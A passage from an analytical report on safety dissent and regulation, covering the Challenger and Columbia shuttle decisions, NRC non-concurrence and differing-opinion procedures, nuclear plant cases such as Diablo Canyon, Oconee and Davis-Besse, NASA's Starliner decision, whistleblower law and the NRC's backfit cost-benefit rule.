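The estimate is less certain than it looks, because the statisticians had to extrapolate 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight and knew from the accident which variable to study. But Boisjoly had named that variable before the launch, and a rough version of the calculation would have given him the number he lacked. NASA had little interest in such calculations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything".

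### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered the damaged wing and melted its structure. All seven astronauts died.

NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed any debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had nevertheless come off the same part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on about one in ten of the flights with usable pictures. Classing such a loss as an "in-flight anomaly" put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly. Before the next launch, they had to resolve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA recorded four of the six known losses before Columbia's last flight:

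| Flight | Disposition |
| --- | --- |
| June 1983 | Anomaly, closed after repairs to the shuttle's heat protection, with no correction to the foam |
| January 1990 | Anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes in the foam |
| June 1992 | Two anomalies: one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", another said the foam loss was not a safety issue |
| October 2002 | No anomaly, only an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix |

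Nobody noticed the other two until the Board had NASA search its films after the accident.

An accepted risk is a danger that managers have decided to live with, but shuttle managers came to blur the difference between an accepted risk and no danger at all. As the shuttle kept landing safely with damaged tiles, they increasingly saw foam as a maintenance matter that added repairs between flights.

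In October 2002 NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the latest loss of foam from the shuttle's external tank as an anomaly. The programme's managers declined, so they did not have to resolve the issue before the next launch. They assigned an "action" instead, but its deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return, and NASA launched two missions before the issue was resolved. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the International Space Station's construction schedule had probably influenced the decision.

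NASA's safety office supported the decision to fly by estimating a 99% chance that no foam would come off that area. The estimate left out three earlier losses and did not account for flights without pictures. The Board's figure of one loss in ten flights implies a chance of about 90%. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, reread the case for flying with the foam problem and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is".

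#### The requests for images

Analysts saw the strike on film the day after launch, but couldn't tell exactly where the foam had hit. A team of NASA and contractor engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a program tested on much smaller projectiles. The foam was about 400 times larger than the standard debris in its database. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage, though nobody had checked whether that was true for debris of this size.

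Better pictures would have helped, and NASA managers received three requests for them. The head of the photo group asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager. A contractor's manager phoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration. Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the damage team, emailed his engineering managers. Hale and Austin both approached the Department of Defense, which could photograph the shuttle in orbit. On 22 January NASA cancelled its request to the department within 90 minutes of making it.

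Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they all said no. She didn't ask the team analysing the strike. Its members then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need". This meant showing that the damage was bad before they could get the images they needed to assess it.

Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. Spaceflight Now reports that the Board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. NASA later set up a formal dissent procedure.

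Ham also said, according to notes the Columbia Accident Investigation Board obtained, that NASA couldn't do anything about damage even if it saw some. Nobody could test that belief without knowing what the damage was. After the accident, the Board had NASA study whether Atlantis could have rescued the crew, or whether the astronauts could have patched the wing. Turning the shuttle to take the pictures would have interrupted the science experiments. When debris hit Atlantis in 1988, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm, but Columbia wasn't carrying an arm.

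Thiokol's managers had overruled a firm engineering verdict, but Columbia's engineers had not reached one. On 24 January the damage team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, while stressing how uncertain the analysis was. The management team heard a short spoken summary, asked no technical questions, and took the failure to show danger as evidence of safety.

### Habit or gamble

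In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to what she calls the normalization of deviance, an explanation that does not assume managers knew they were gambling. People see a part behave in a way its design did not allow, analyse it, and decide that they can tolerate it. When the shuttle returns safely, they come to see the damage as normal, and they compare the next, slightly worse case with that experience instead of with the original design.

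The designers had expected no erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings, but by September 1984 Mulloy was presenting "allowable" erosion at flight reviews, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. In April 1985 an O-ring eroded by 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum of 0.070 inches that a later model predicted, and flights continued.

Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, is that the division of work and the rules for reporting can keep information from people who need it, even if nobody means to hide it. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing on the seals warned that low temperature made leaks more likely. The version that reached NASA's top-level review was one page long and didn't mention temperature.

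The rival account is that managers knew the danger and took the risk anyway. Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, and the commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Others suspected political pressure to launch before the president's State of the Union address, but Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that nobody proved it. The Columbia Board, which adopted much of Vaughan's account, rejected Feynman's comparison because a person playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill.

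Some evidence suggests that managers believed the foam was harmless, rather than knowingly gambling to keep to the schedule. After Columbia broke up, the programme manager still doubted that foam was the cause, although that belief could no longer help him meet a schedule. NASA had also grounded its shuttles, sometimes for months, over other faults it considered dangerous, such as damaged wiring. Managers willing to gamble to stay on schedule would probably have flown with those faults too. Ham's "lousy" email is evidence against this, but she seems to have doubted the written justification more than the safety of the wing.

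The evidence on Challenger is more mixed. Lund had received Boisjoly's memo six months earlier, and had written in August 1985 that a leak at any joint "would be catastrophic". NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but it didn't. Structural secrecy can't fully explain a failure to follow a rule meant to prevent it. Normalization explains the years of flying with damaged seals well, but it is a weaker explanation for the last night, when engineers told their managers plainly that this flight was outside their experience.

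The two accounts call for different remedies. The threat of punishment may deter a manager who knows he is gambling, but it will do little to stop one who believes the shuttle is safe. In his case, a better safeguard is a limit that engineers set before the first deviation and that the project can't relax on its own.

### Warnings that come to nothing

Inquiries examine warnings that came before disasters, and in hindsight those warnings look obvious. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 warnings a year, and five concern hazards that will cause a disaster. Investigators will find a clear warning before each disaster, but a manager who believed all 1,000 warnings would have been wrong about 995 of them. Shuttle managers dealt with many anomalies on every mission and couldn't have stopped for all of them.

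Foam had come off the bipod ramp on six known flights without destroying a shuttle, so these incidents looked like false alarms. But six safe landings are weak evidence that foam loss is safe. Even if each foam loss had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

The objection that a warning looks convincing only in hindsight is weaker when the response would have been inexpensive. If a check costs one ten-thousandth as much as the disaster it would reliably prevent, it is worth making even when only one warning in 200 is real, because the expected saving is 50 times the cost. Engineers proposed modest responses before both shuttle disasters. On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or later the next day, and Columbia's engineers wanted photographs.

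Even checks that need few resources must be prioritised, because people stop responding to alarms that go off constantly. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* treats the warning threshold as something to optimise, and uses the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as an example. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback studied those tiles in 1990 and, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, put the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with debris responsible for about 40% of it. About 85% of the risk came from 15% of the tile area. Managers could use a map of that risk to ignore most dents and closely examine the few that mattered.

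Accident reports can't show how often warnings prove right, because they leave out false alarms and warnings that prevented accidents. If NASA had waited for a warmer day in January 1986, the seals would probably have held, and Boisjoly might have been remembered as the engineer who delayed a launch for no reason. Some warnings are never counted at all. Members of Columbia's damage team told investigators they had feared ridicule if they spoke up, and Rocha's email existed only as a printout.

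An organisation can measure the accuracy of its warnings without waiting for accidents. It can log the specific damage the engineer expects with each warning, then compare that with what inspectors find when they open the equipment. NASA recovered its boosters after most flights and could examine the seals. If engineers had written down before each launch how much damage they expected at that day's temperature, managers could have checked their predictions long before anyone proposed launching at 31°F.

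## Formal dissent and whistleblower protection

Rodney Rocha never sent his email about Columbia because doing so would have meant going over his managers' heads. A dissent procedure makes that step an ordinary part of the job. Employees who disagree with a safety decision can submit a form that a named manager must read, and they get a reasoned answer, but they don't get a vote on the decision.

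The NRC has one of the most detailed procedures for formal dissent. Staff can use one process while a decision is in draft and another after the agency adopts it.

### Objecting to a draft

NRC documents circulate for agreement, or concurrence, before a manager signs them, and an employee who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence. Under the NRC's (2020) rules, the employee must have written or contributed to the document, been assigned to review it, or been asked to concur. Managers may let other employees take part, but contractors can't use this process.

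The employee normally has to try an informal discussion first. If that fails, they explain their reasons and preferred alternative on a form, which their supervisor reads and may comment on. A senior executive, usually the one directly above the manager who will sign the document, then oversees the case and picks a coordinator. The coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with the employee and writes an evaluation if the employee wants one. Everyone on the concurrence list sees the form, and colleagues who have already agreed to the document can change their minds.

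The document normally does not go out until the executive has signed the answer. This gives the employee some leverage, because managers with a deadline have a reason to settle. Under the 2020 rules, there was no time limit, and nobody should hold the employee accountable for the delay. But the executive can still reject every point and let the document go out unchanged.

Outsiders see a non-concurrence form only if the employee asks for its release and management agrees. In February 2026 the NRC's executive director for operations, Mike King, sent the agency's commissioners a plan to change reactor inspections, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. He estimated that the plan and earlier changes would together cut direct inspection hours by 38%. A non-concurrence disputed one part of the plan, the test for deciding whether a problem is serious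 enough to document. The commissioners received the objection and the response to it in an enclosure that the agency withheld from the public. They approved the plan on 25 March, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The disputed test affects only how the NRC records problems of very low significance, which plants must still correct. The objection may therefore have been minor, but nobody outside the agency can read it to check.

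### Objecting to a settled position

Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. The rules that the NRC (2023) issued divided the work like this:

| Step | Who does it | Target in business days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen the filing | Programme manager and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Try to settle informally | Programme manager, employee and decision-maker | 10 |
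| Choose a panel | The same people and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Review and report | Panel, normally of three | 75 |
| Decide | Head of the office or region concerned, or a deputy | 30 |

The targets add up to 135 business days, or more than six months. The panel's chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from another office. The employee can suggest panel members, and one of them normally serves. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position.

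The panel's report doesn't bind the decision-maker, who normally runs the office that produced the disputed document. The argument for this arrangement is that the decision-maker knows the subject and will have to answer for the result. But to side with the employee, that manager has to rule that their own office got something wrong. An employee who loses can appeal to the executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them, but contractors can't appeal. The target for an appeal was another 77 business days, with no second panel, and the outcome is final.

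The file is again published only if the employee requests it and management agrees, although anyone can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The procedure does not cover anonymous filings, but an employee who wants to stay unnamed can ask a manager to file on their behalf.

Few organisations accept formal dissent as broadly as the NRC. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, compared the NRC with others and noted that the air traffic arm of the FAA accepted non-concurrence only on management directives, and only for serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. Harrison recommended that the NRC have an ombudsman, as NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer did, because an ombudsman might settle more disputes informally.

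### The March 2026 revision

In March 2026 the NRC shortened its targets for resolving staff objections, as Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days to 11 to 21. A new screening tool ranks each objection by safety significance, which determines how much effort it gets. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish it, and the agency won't re-examine an issue it has already addressed.

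King's reasons were that the process had been slow and many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Staff use the two routes about ten times a year or less, but each case can considerably delay other work. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had also told the agency to keep delays in proportion to the safety significance of the objection.

Complaints about slowness predate the current drive to reform the NRC. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two routes from interviews, surveys and written comments, and the agency's tracking data confirmed those about timeliness. The people he interviewed largely agreed that effort should match the importance of the issue and that the agency should not make it harder to file. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), published by a group that promotes nuclear energy, reports that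 a June 2025 workshop of former commissioners, managers and staff reached a similar view on matching effort to importance.

A quick review can also improve safety, because a differing professional opinion disputes a position already in force. If the employee is right, the hazard remains while the panel deliberates.

But 21 days is less than a third of the time the panel alone used to have for its report. The agency had tried the new process on only two cases when it announced the change. Both were non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average, and they are weak evidence of whether a panel can check a disputed flood or earthquake calculation in four weeks.

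The screening tool has a more basic weakness, which is that the dispute is often about how significant the hazard is. A reviewer who used Boeing's severity rating for MCAS to decide how closely to examine an engineer's objection would have given it little scrutiny. The NRC could reduce this problem by having someone outside the office involved in the dispute rank the hazard's significance, and by letting the employee challenge that ranking before the review begins.

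King says the revision won't make reviews less thorough. Some of his staff are more worried about filing a dissent at all. ProPublica reported the same month that, according to career officials, some employees were afraid they could lose their jobs if they voiced dissent. One official said that people "think twice" before raising anything the industry or the White House might dislike.

### Earthquake faults at Diablo Canyon

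Michael Peck used both NRC routes. He was the agency's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast, when its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported in January 2011 on a newly discovered fault close to the shore. PG&E's figures suggested that this fault and two others nearby could shake the site with peak accelerations of 0.6 to 0.7 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity).

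The plant had two earthquake limits. Its original design basis required safety equipment to withstand 0.4 g under strict engineering assumptions. After geologists found the larger Hosgri fault offshore, PG&E showed that the plant could survive 0.75 g from that fault, but under more lenient assumptions. Peck argued that the plant had to pass the strict test for the newly analysed faults. Until PG&E showed that it did, he said, the plant was operating outside its licence and should shut down. The NRC compared the estimates for those faults with the 0.75 g limit and saw no immediate danger.

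In January 2012 Peck declined to concur in an inspection report on how PG&E had handled the new information. He filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013 and appealed when it was rejected. The executive director denied the appeal in September 2014. By then the Associated Press had obtained and reported on the filing, and the NRC released the case file soon after the final decision.

Peck argued mainly about what the licence required, while the agency responded mainly about whether the plant would survive, so both could have been right. Under the 2026 rules, an objection that a plant has not met its licence conditions would probably rank low if the agency already believed the equipment would hold, even though those conditions exist so that nobody has to rely on that belief.

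The faults did get a fuller analysis through a separate process, which began after Fukushima when the NRC told every American nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake and flood hazards. PG&E submitted a probabilistic earthquake assessment in 2018, and NRC staff concluded the next year that no further changes were needed. A 2022 state law allows the reactors to run until 2029 and 2030, about five years longer than planned.

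Peck moved to the NRC's training centre in Tennessee. He later complained to the Department of Labor that the NRC had retaliated against him. A federal appeals court rejected his case in 2021 because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity from such claims under the nuclear whistleblower law. The court did not decide whether the NRC had retaliated. The NRC's 2023 handbook still mentioned a complaint under that law as a possible response to reprisal.

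### The dam above Oconee

The Oconee plant in South Carolina has three reactors about 11 miles downstream of Jocassee Dam. Duke Energy owns both the plant and the dam. A five-foot wall protected the plant's standby shutdown facility, the only means of cooling the reactors if a flood disabled everything else. A study for Duke in the early 1990s had estimated that a dam failure could flood the plant to a depth of more than 16 feet.

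NRC analysts later put the chance of such a failure at roughly 1 in 3,600 per year, or about 0.6% over 20 years. The annual figure is nearly 280 times the one-in-a-million cut-off in the earlier screening example. The analysts based their estimate on the record of similar dams, not on any known defect at Jocassee, so one could argue that a well-kept dam is safer than average.

The NRC was divided about how hard to press Duke. In April 2009 Melanie Galloway, a deputy director in the division that assesses risk, filed a non-concurrence on a letter to the company because she wanted firmer action. In June 2010 the agency confirmed a list of temporary precautions that Duke would take while it worked on a permanent solution.

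Richard Perkins, an NRC risk engineer, led a study of floods from dam failures upstream of nuclear plants. The agency published the study in March 2012 but blacked out much of the material about the Oconee nuclear plant as security-sensitive. In September, Perkins complained to the NRC's inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the agency. He alleged that staff had misused the security label to hide information that would embarrass the NRC. A few days later, his colleague Lawrence Criscione wrote to the agency's chairman about the dam upstream of Oconee and sent copies to members of Congress and their staff.

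The argument for secrecy was that a saboteur could use details of what would happen if the dam broke. Criscione argued that any danger serious enough to hide from terrorists should be fixed quickly. Both arguments have some force, but secrecy also kept the information from people living near the plant, who might have pressed Duke to act.

The inspector general's office investigated Criscione for sending out his letter and referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who declined to bring charges. He kept his job, but a colleague who saw a risk engineer face possible prosecution for writing to Congress would have had reason to keep quiet.

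The NRC made Perkins's study part of the reassessment it required of all plants after Fukushima. Duke improved Oconee's flood protection and recalculated the flood using a smaller breach in the dam, which reduced the estimated flooding at the plant. When Duke applied to run the reactors into the 2050s, Jeffrey Mitman, a retired NRC analyst who had worked on the problem, argued on behalf of environmental groups that the agency still understated the risk. The NRC rejected the challenge and renewed the licences in March 2025.

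At both plants, the broader analysis came from an instruction the agency gave the whole industry after a disaster in Japan. Objections from Peck and the Oconee engineers may have influenced what the agency asked for, but they could not force it to request the analysis.

### NASA's second chain of command

The Columbia investigators found that NASA's shuttle programme controlled the money, the schedule and the technical requirements at once, and could relax the requirements when they got in the way. NASA responded by creating technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, which report through their own managers and don't depend on a project for their funding. Before a project can accept a risk to a crew, the technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the crew or its representatives must consent to it.

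NASA also adopted a procedure called formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, accept it while recording the disagreement, or ask a higher level to decide. In the last case, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and the points they dispute, and present them together to the next level of management. The dispute can go up to NASA's administrator. Once someone asks for a higher decision, a manager can't treat the disagreement as settled at his own level, as Lawrence Mulloy did before the Challenger launch.

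In 2024, NASA had to decide under this system whether Boeing's Starliner capsule should bring two astronauts home. The capsule had taken Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June for a stay of about eight days. On the way, it leaked helium and five of its 28 manoeuvring thrusters failed, though four later worked again. Boeing believed that the capsule could return the crew safely. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal in the thrusters swell, but NASA's engineers couldn't predict how the thrusters would behave on the return.

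On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, referred to Challenger and Columbia when he announced the decision. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March, after more than nine months in space.

The safe landing doesn't mean the decision was wrong. In August nobody could show that the thrusters would fail, but NASA did not require anyone to. This reversed the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers had faced in 1986. NASA also had an alternative, which Columbia's managers did not think they had. Waiting for SpaceX was expensive and disruptive, but those drawbacks were small compared with the possible loss of two lives.

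The investigation NASA published in February 2026 is much more critical. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and NASA had let astronauts fly before anyone fully understood why. The investigators described heated meetings about the return, and some people told them that managers dismissed views that conflicted with the managers' preferred outcome. Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. He said the wish to keep a second company able to carry crews had influenced decisions.

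The technical authorities had existed for nearly two decades when NASA approved the launch with an unexplained fault. People file a formal dissent only if they think it is worth the trouble, and those who expect managers to dismiss it may not try. NASA's leaders and the press paid attention to the August decision every week. The decision to launch didn't get that scrutiny, and there was no capsule already in trouble to focus people's attention.

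### What whistleblower law adds

An internal procedure can promise that nobody will suffer for using it. Whistleblower law gives the employee somewhere else to go if the promise fails. The protection varies a good deal between industries in the United States:

| Law | Who it mainly protects | Time to complain | Route to a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy Reorganization Act | Workers at nuclear plants and their contractors | 180 days | Labor Department hearing, or federal court if the department takes more than a year |
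| AIR21 | Workers at airlines and aircraft manufacturers | 90 days | Labor Department hearing |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Most other private-sector workers who raise safety concerns | 30 days | Only if the Labor Department sues |

A chemical plant worker may have a month to complain and no right to sue independently, while a nuclear worker has six months and can eventually go to court. Workers who win can get their jobs back and receive lost pay and compensation.

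The nuclear and aviation laws also make it easier for employees to prove retaliation. The employee has to show that raising the concern contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. But an engineer can win a case about her dismissal without anyone checking whether the pumps would flood, because the judge has to decide only why the company dismissed her.

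John Barnett, a former quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing builds the 787, complained of retaliation in January 2017. The FAA investigated his safety concerns that year and confirmed some of them, including that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. It ordered the company to correct the problem, but Barnett's retaliation case was still undecided when he died in March 2024. The FAA acted on the parts because it had authority over them, and it could have done so after an anonymous tip.

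Federal employees come closest to a right to an investigation. They can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. If the office finds it substantially likely that the report is right, it can require the head of the employee's agency to investigate and answer in writing. The office then sends the answer to the president and Congress. But the agency investigates itself, and the office can't order it to change anything. Employees of private companies have no equivalent under the laws in the table.

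### Filings and fear

FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* gives a proposed cut of 196 jobs as 7% of the workforce, which implies that the NRC has about 2,800 staff. Ten formal objections a year would be about one for every 280 employees. That could mean that most disagreements end in a conversation, as the rules intend, or that people keep quiet. Harrison's interviewees thought the number wasn't a useful measure of how well the procedure worked, because it could rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

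Official figures on retaliation leave the same doubt because they don't count people who never complained. Nieh (2026), the NRC's chairman, told Congress that the agency had no confirmed cases in fiscal 2025 of supervisors failing to meet its standards for protecting whistleblowers. The NRC's investigations of alleged retaliation in the nuclear industry increased that year but stayed well below pre-pandemic levels, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). ProPublica's handful of anonymous interviews with officials can establish that some staff are afraid, but not how many.

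Shortages of staff and money may weaken the procedure even if nobody discourages its use. FedScoop reports that in the 16 months to May 2026 the NRC lost 510 employees, many of them senior specialists, and hired 59. A panel needs people who understand the subject and had no part in the original decision, and in a narrow field there may be few left. The White House has also proposed a 24.2% cut in funding for the inspector general's office, which investigates complaints of reprisal inside the agency.

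In September 2026, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, two senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, asked the agency for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its current reforms, along with management's responses. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), gave the agency 15 days. Congress could use management's responses to count how often an objection had changed a decision, which it can't learn from the yearly number of filings.

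## What a regulator can order

After Fukushima, the NRC got new flood and earthquake studies from every American nuclear plant by sending the operators a formal demand for information. An operator has to answer such a demand but doesn't have to build anything. To require a higher flood wall, the agency must issue a stronger directive, and if the plant is already licensed, the agency must usually show first that the wall is worth the money.

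### From a bulletin to a shutdown

NRC directives range from requests to orders that shut down a reactor. Their legal basis is mostly in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR).

| Directive | What the operator must do | What it may refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulletin | Reply in writing | The inspections or repairs requested, if it explains why or offers an alternative |
| Demand for information (10 CFR 50.54(f)) | Answer under oath | Any change to the plant |
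| Order | Make the change by the stated date | Nothing once the order takes effect, though it can demand a hearing |
| Licence condition | Comply for as long as the condition stands | Nothing, though it can apply to amend the licence |
| Shutdown order | Stop the reactor | Nothing while the order is in force |

The NRC sends a bulletin when several plants may share an urgent problem. It normally includes a demand for information, which operators must answer. The answers help the agency decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Unless the agency is only checking that a plant complies with its existing licence, it must show that the possible safety significance of the issue justifies the burden of answering. This standard is modest, and an old silt line on a mill wall might well be enough to meet it.

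An operator can challenge an order at a hearing. The order usually takes effect only after the hearing is decided, but the NRC can make it effective immediately if safety requires it or the violation was wilful. In November 2026 the agency created faster tracks for contested licensing hearings, but they do not cover enforcement cases, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

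The NRC rarely has to order a shutdown, because every licence requires the operator to stop the reactor if certain safety equipment is out of service for too long. It ordered one at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in March 1987, after learning that staff had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

Operators have also found it hard to refuse requests that have no legal force. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1994 study by the consultancy Towers Perrin in which 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. Utilities commissioned the study, and it measured employees' perceptions of how inspectors behaved. In 1997, Congress's auditors made the opposite complaint, that the NRC was letting some plants leave safety deficiencies uncorrected.

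### Davis-Besse

In early 2001 workers at the Oconee plant found cracks running around metal nozzles in the lid of a reactor vessel. Such a crack could break a nozzle off and let cooling water escape. That August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Nearly all agreed, but FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

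In November the NRC's staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant by the end of the year, but they never issued it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had planned, and the agency accepted.

The inspection found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a cavity about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the coolant, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

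Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity when the agency agreed to the February date, so the discovery doesn't by itself prove that the decision was unreasonable. But the agency's inspector general concluded in late 2002 that the NRC had agreed largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to have demanded "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant, although the legal standard was whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The people with doubts bore the burden of proof, as they had on the night before the Challenger launch. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the finding and defended his staff's technical judgement.

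The staff had also relied on bad information from FirstEnergy, which had described its earlier inspections of the lid as more complete than they were. The plant's own problem reports from 2000 recorded rust-coloured deposits there. In 2006 the company accepted that employees had knowingly misled the agency and paid $28 million to settle the criminal case. Prosecutors were able to enforce the duty to answer truthfully, but the settlement came four years after the plant had been in danger.

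FirstEnergy would probably not have given up six weeks of operation without the threat of the order, even though it was never issued. A regulator can get a lot by threatening to use a power, but it has to be willing to use that power when the operator's counter-offer isn't good enough.

### The backfit rule

Davis-Besse's licence already prohibited running the reactor with that kind of leak, so the NRC could act on one without imposing a new requirement. To act on a hazard that no existing requirement covers, the agency has to impose a backfit, which is a new safety requirement for an already licensed facility.

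The definition in eCFR's *Backfitting*, the text of 10 CFR 50.109, takes in changes to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation. It includes changes that result from a new staff interpretation of an old rule. Before imposing one, the NRC must normally carry out a documented analysis and show that:

- the change would bring a substantial increase in the overall protection of public health and safety, or of the common defence and security;
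- the direct and indirect costs are justified in view of that increase.

The analysis can include workers' radiation exposure, lost production and any danger from making the plant more complicated. It can also include the burden on NRC staff, so a shortage of reviewers can count against a safety improvement.

Neither test applies if the change is needed to make a plant comply with its licence or existing rules, if it is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate. In those cases the agency has to document its reasons, though in an emergency it can do so after acting. If a change is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must order it whatever it costs, and can consider cost only when choosing between methods that would all be good enough.

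In 1987 a federal appeals court forced the agency to make this distinction clear by striking down an earlier version of the rule, which could have let the NRC weigh costs even when deciding what adequate protection required. But Congress has never defined "adequate protection", and the commissioners judge it case by case. They may hesitate to invoke it, because saying that a plant needs a flood wall for adequate protection implies that the plant has been running without adequate protection until now.

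Operators had good reasons to want a rule of this kind. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC issued new requirements so often that plant operators complained in a 1981 survey of being distracted from running the plants safely. Changing requirements can also delay construction. Longstreth and colleagues compare two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The first got its operating licence six years after its construction permit, while the second, which was under construction at the time of the accident, took 13 years. Utilities were also delaying projects for financial reasons then, so regulation explains only part of the difference.

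#### What a fix is worth

Suppose an NRC engineer proposes a flood barrier that would lower the frequency of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 per year. Suppose also that such an accident would give the surrounding population a combined dose of 2 million person-rem, for instance one rem each to 2 million people. On average, the barrier would prevent:

0.00001 × 2,000,000 = 20 person-rem per year

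The NRC (2022) values each person-rem at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. It gets this figure by multiplying $9.0 million, the value it places on a statistical life, by a cancer death risk of 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem. The health benefit of the barrier is therefore:

20 × $5,200 = $104,000 per year

Over 20 years that comes to $2.08 million, or about $1.1 million if the analysts discount future benefits at 7% a year. A $5 million barrier would therefore fail the test. It would have failed by a wider margin under the agency's previous value of $2,000 per person-rem, which dated from 1995.

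A full analysis also counts damage to property. If the accident would cost $100 billion in abandoned land, clean-up and lost electricity, preventing it is worth another $1 million a year, and the barrier's benefits easily exceed its cost. The decision then depends far more on the price of land and electricity than on the value of a life. The barrier would still have to pass a separate test by substantially increasing protection, and the NRC's guidance treats a risk reduction of about this size as borderline.

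The frequency matters just as much. If the barrier removed a hazard with an annual frequency of 1 in 3,600, the NRC analysts' estimate for a failure of the dam above Oconee, the health benefit alone would be about $2.9 million a year. Disputing the cost of a wall may change an operator's result by a factor of two, but disputing the frequency of a flood, for which the evidence is thinnest when floods are rare, can change it by a factor of 28.

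The calculation adds up small doses to many people, which makes sense only if harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses. If doses below some threshold were harmless, many safety improvements would lose part of their value. The NRC considered a threshold in 2026 and rejected it for lack of scientific evidence, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The agency instead proposed dropping the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable".

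### The flood and earthquake studies

In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to obtain portable pumps and generators and to plan for a long loss of all power. It based the order on adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that the benefits justified the cost. At the same time, it demanded information about floods and earthquakes under 50.54(f), which required operators to recalculate those hazards at their sites using modern methods.

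By Bloomberg's count in 2019, 54 of about 60 plant sites faced at least one kind of flood that exceeded their design basis. At many of them this was less serious than it sounds, because the most common problem was intense local rain, which may leave a few inches of water against a door that staff can block in time. But the design basis underestimated floods from rivers and streams at 25 sites and storm surges at 19.

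NRC staff drafted a rule requiring operators to protect their emergency equipment against the newly estimated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners removed that requirement by three votes to two. The majority argued that the agency hadn't shown the requirement was necessary for adequate protection, or that it passed the backfit tests at every plant. They preferred to deal with each site separately. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented, and Baran called the decision "nonsensical".

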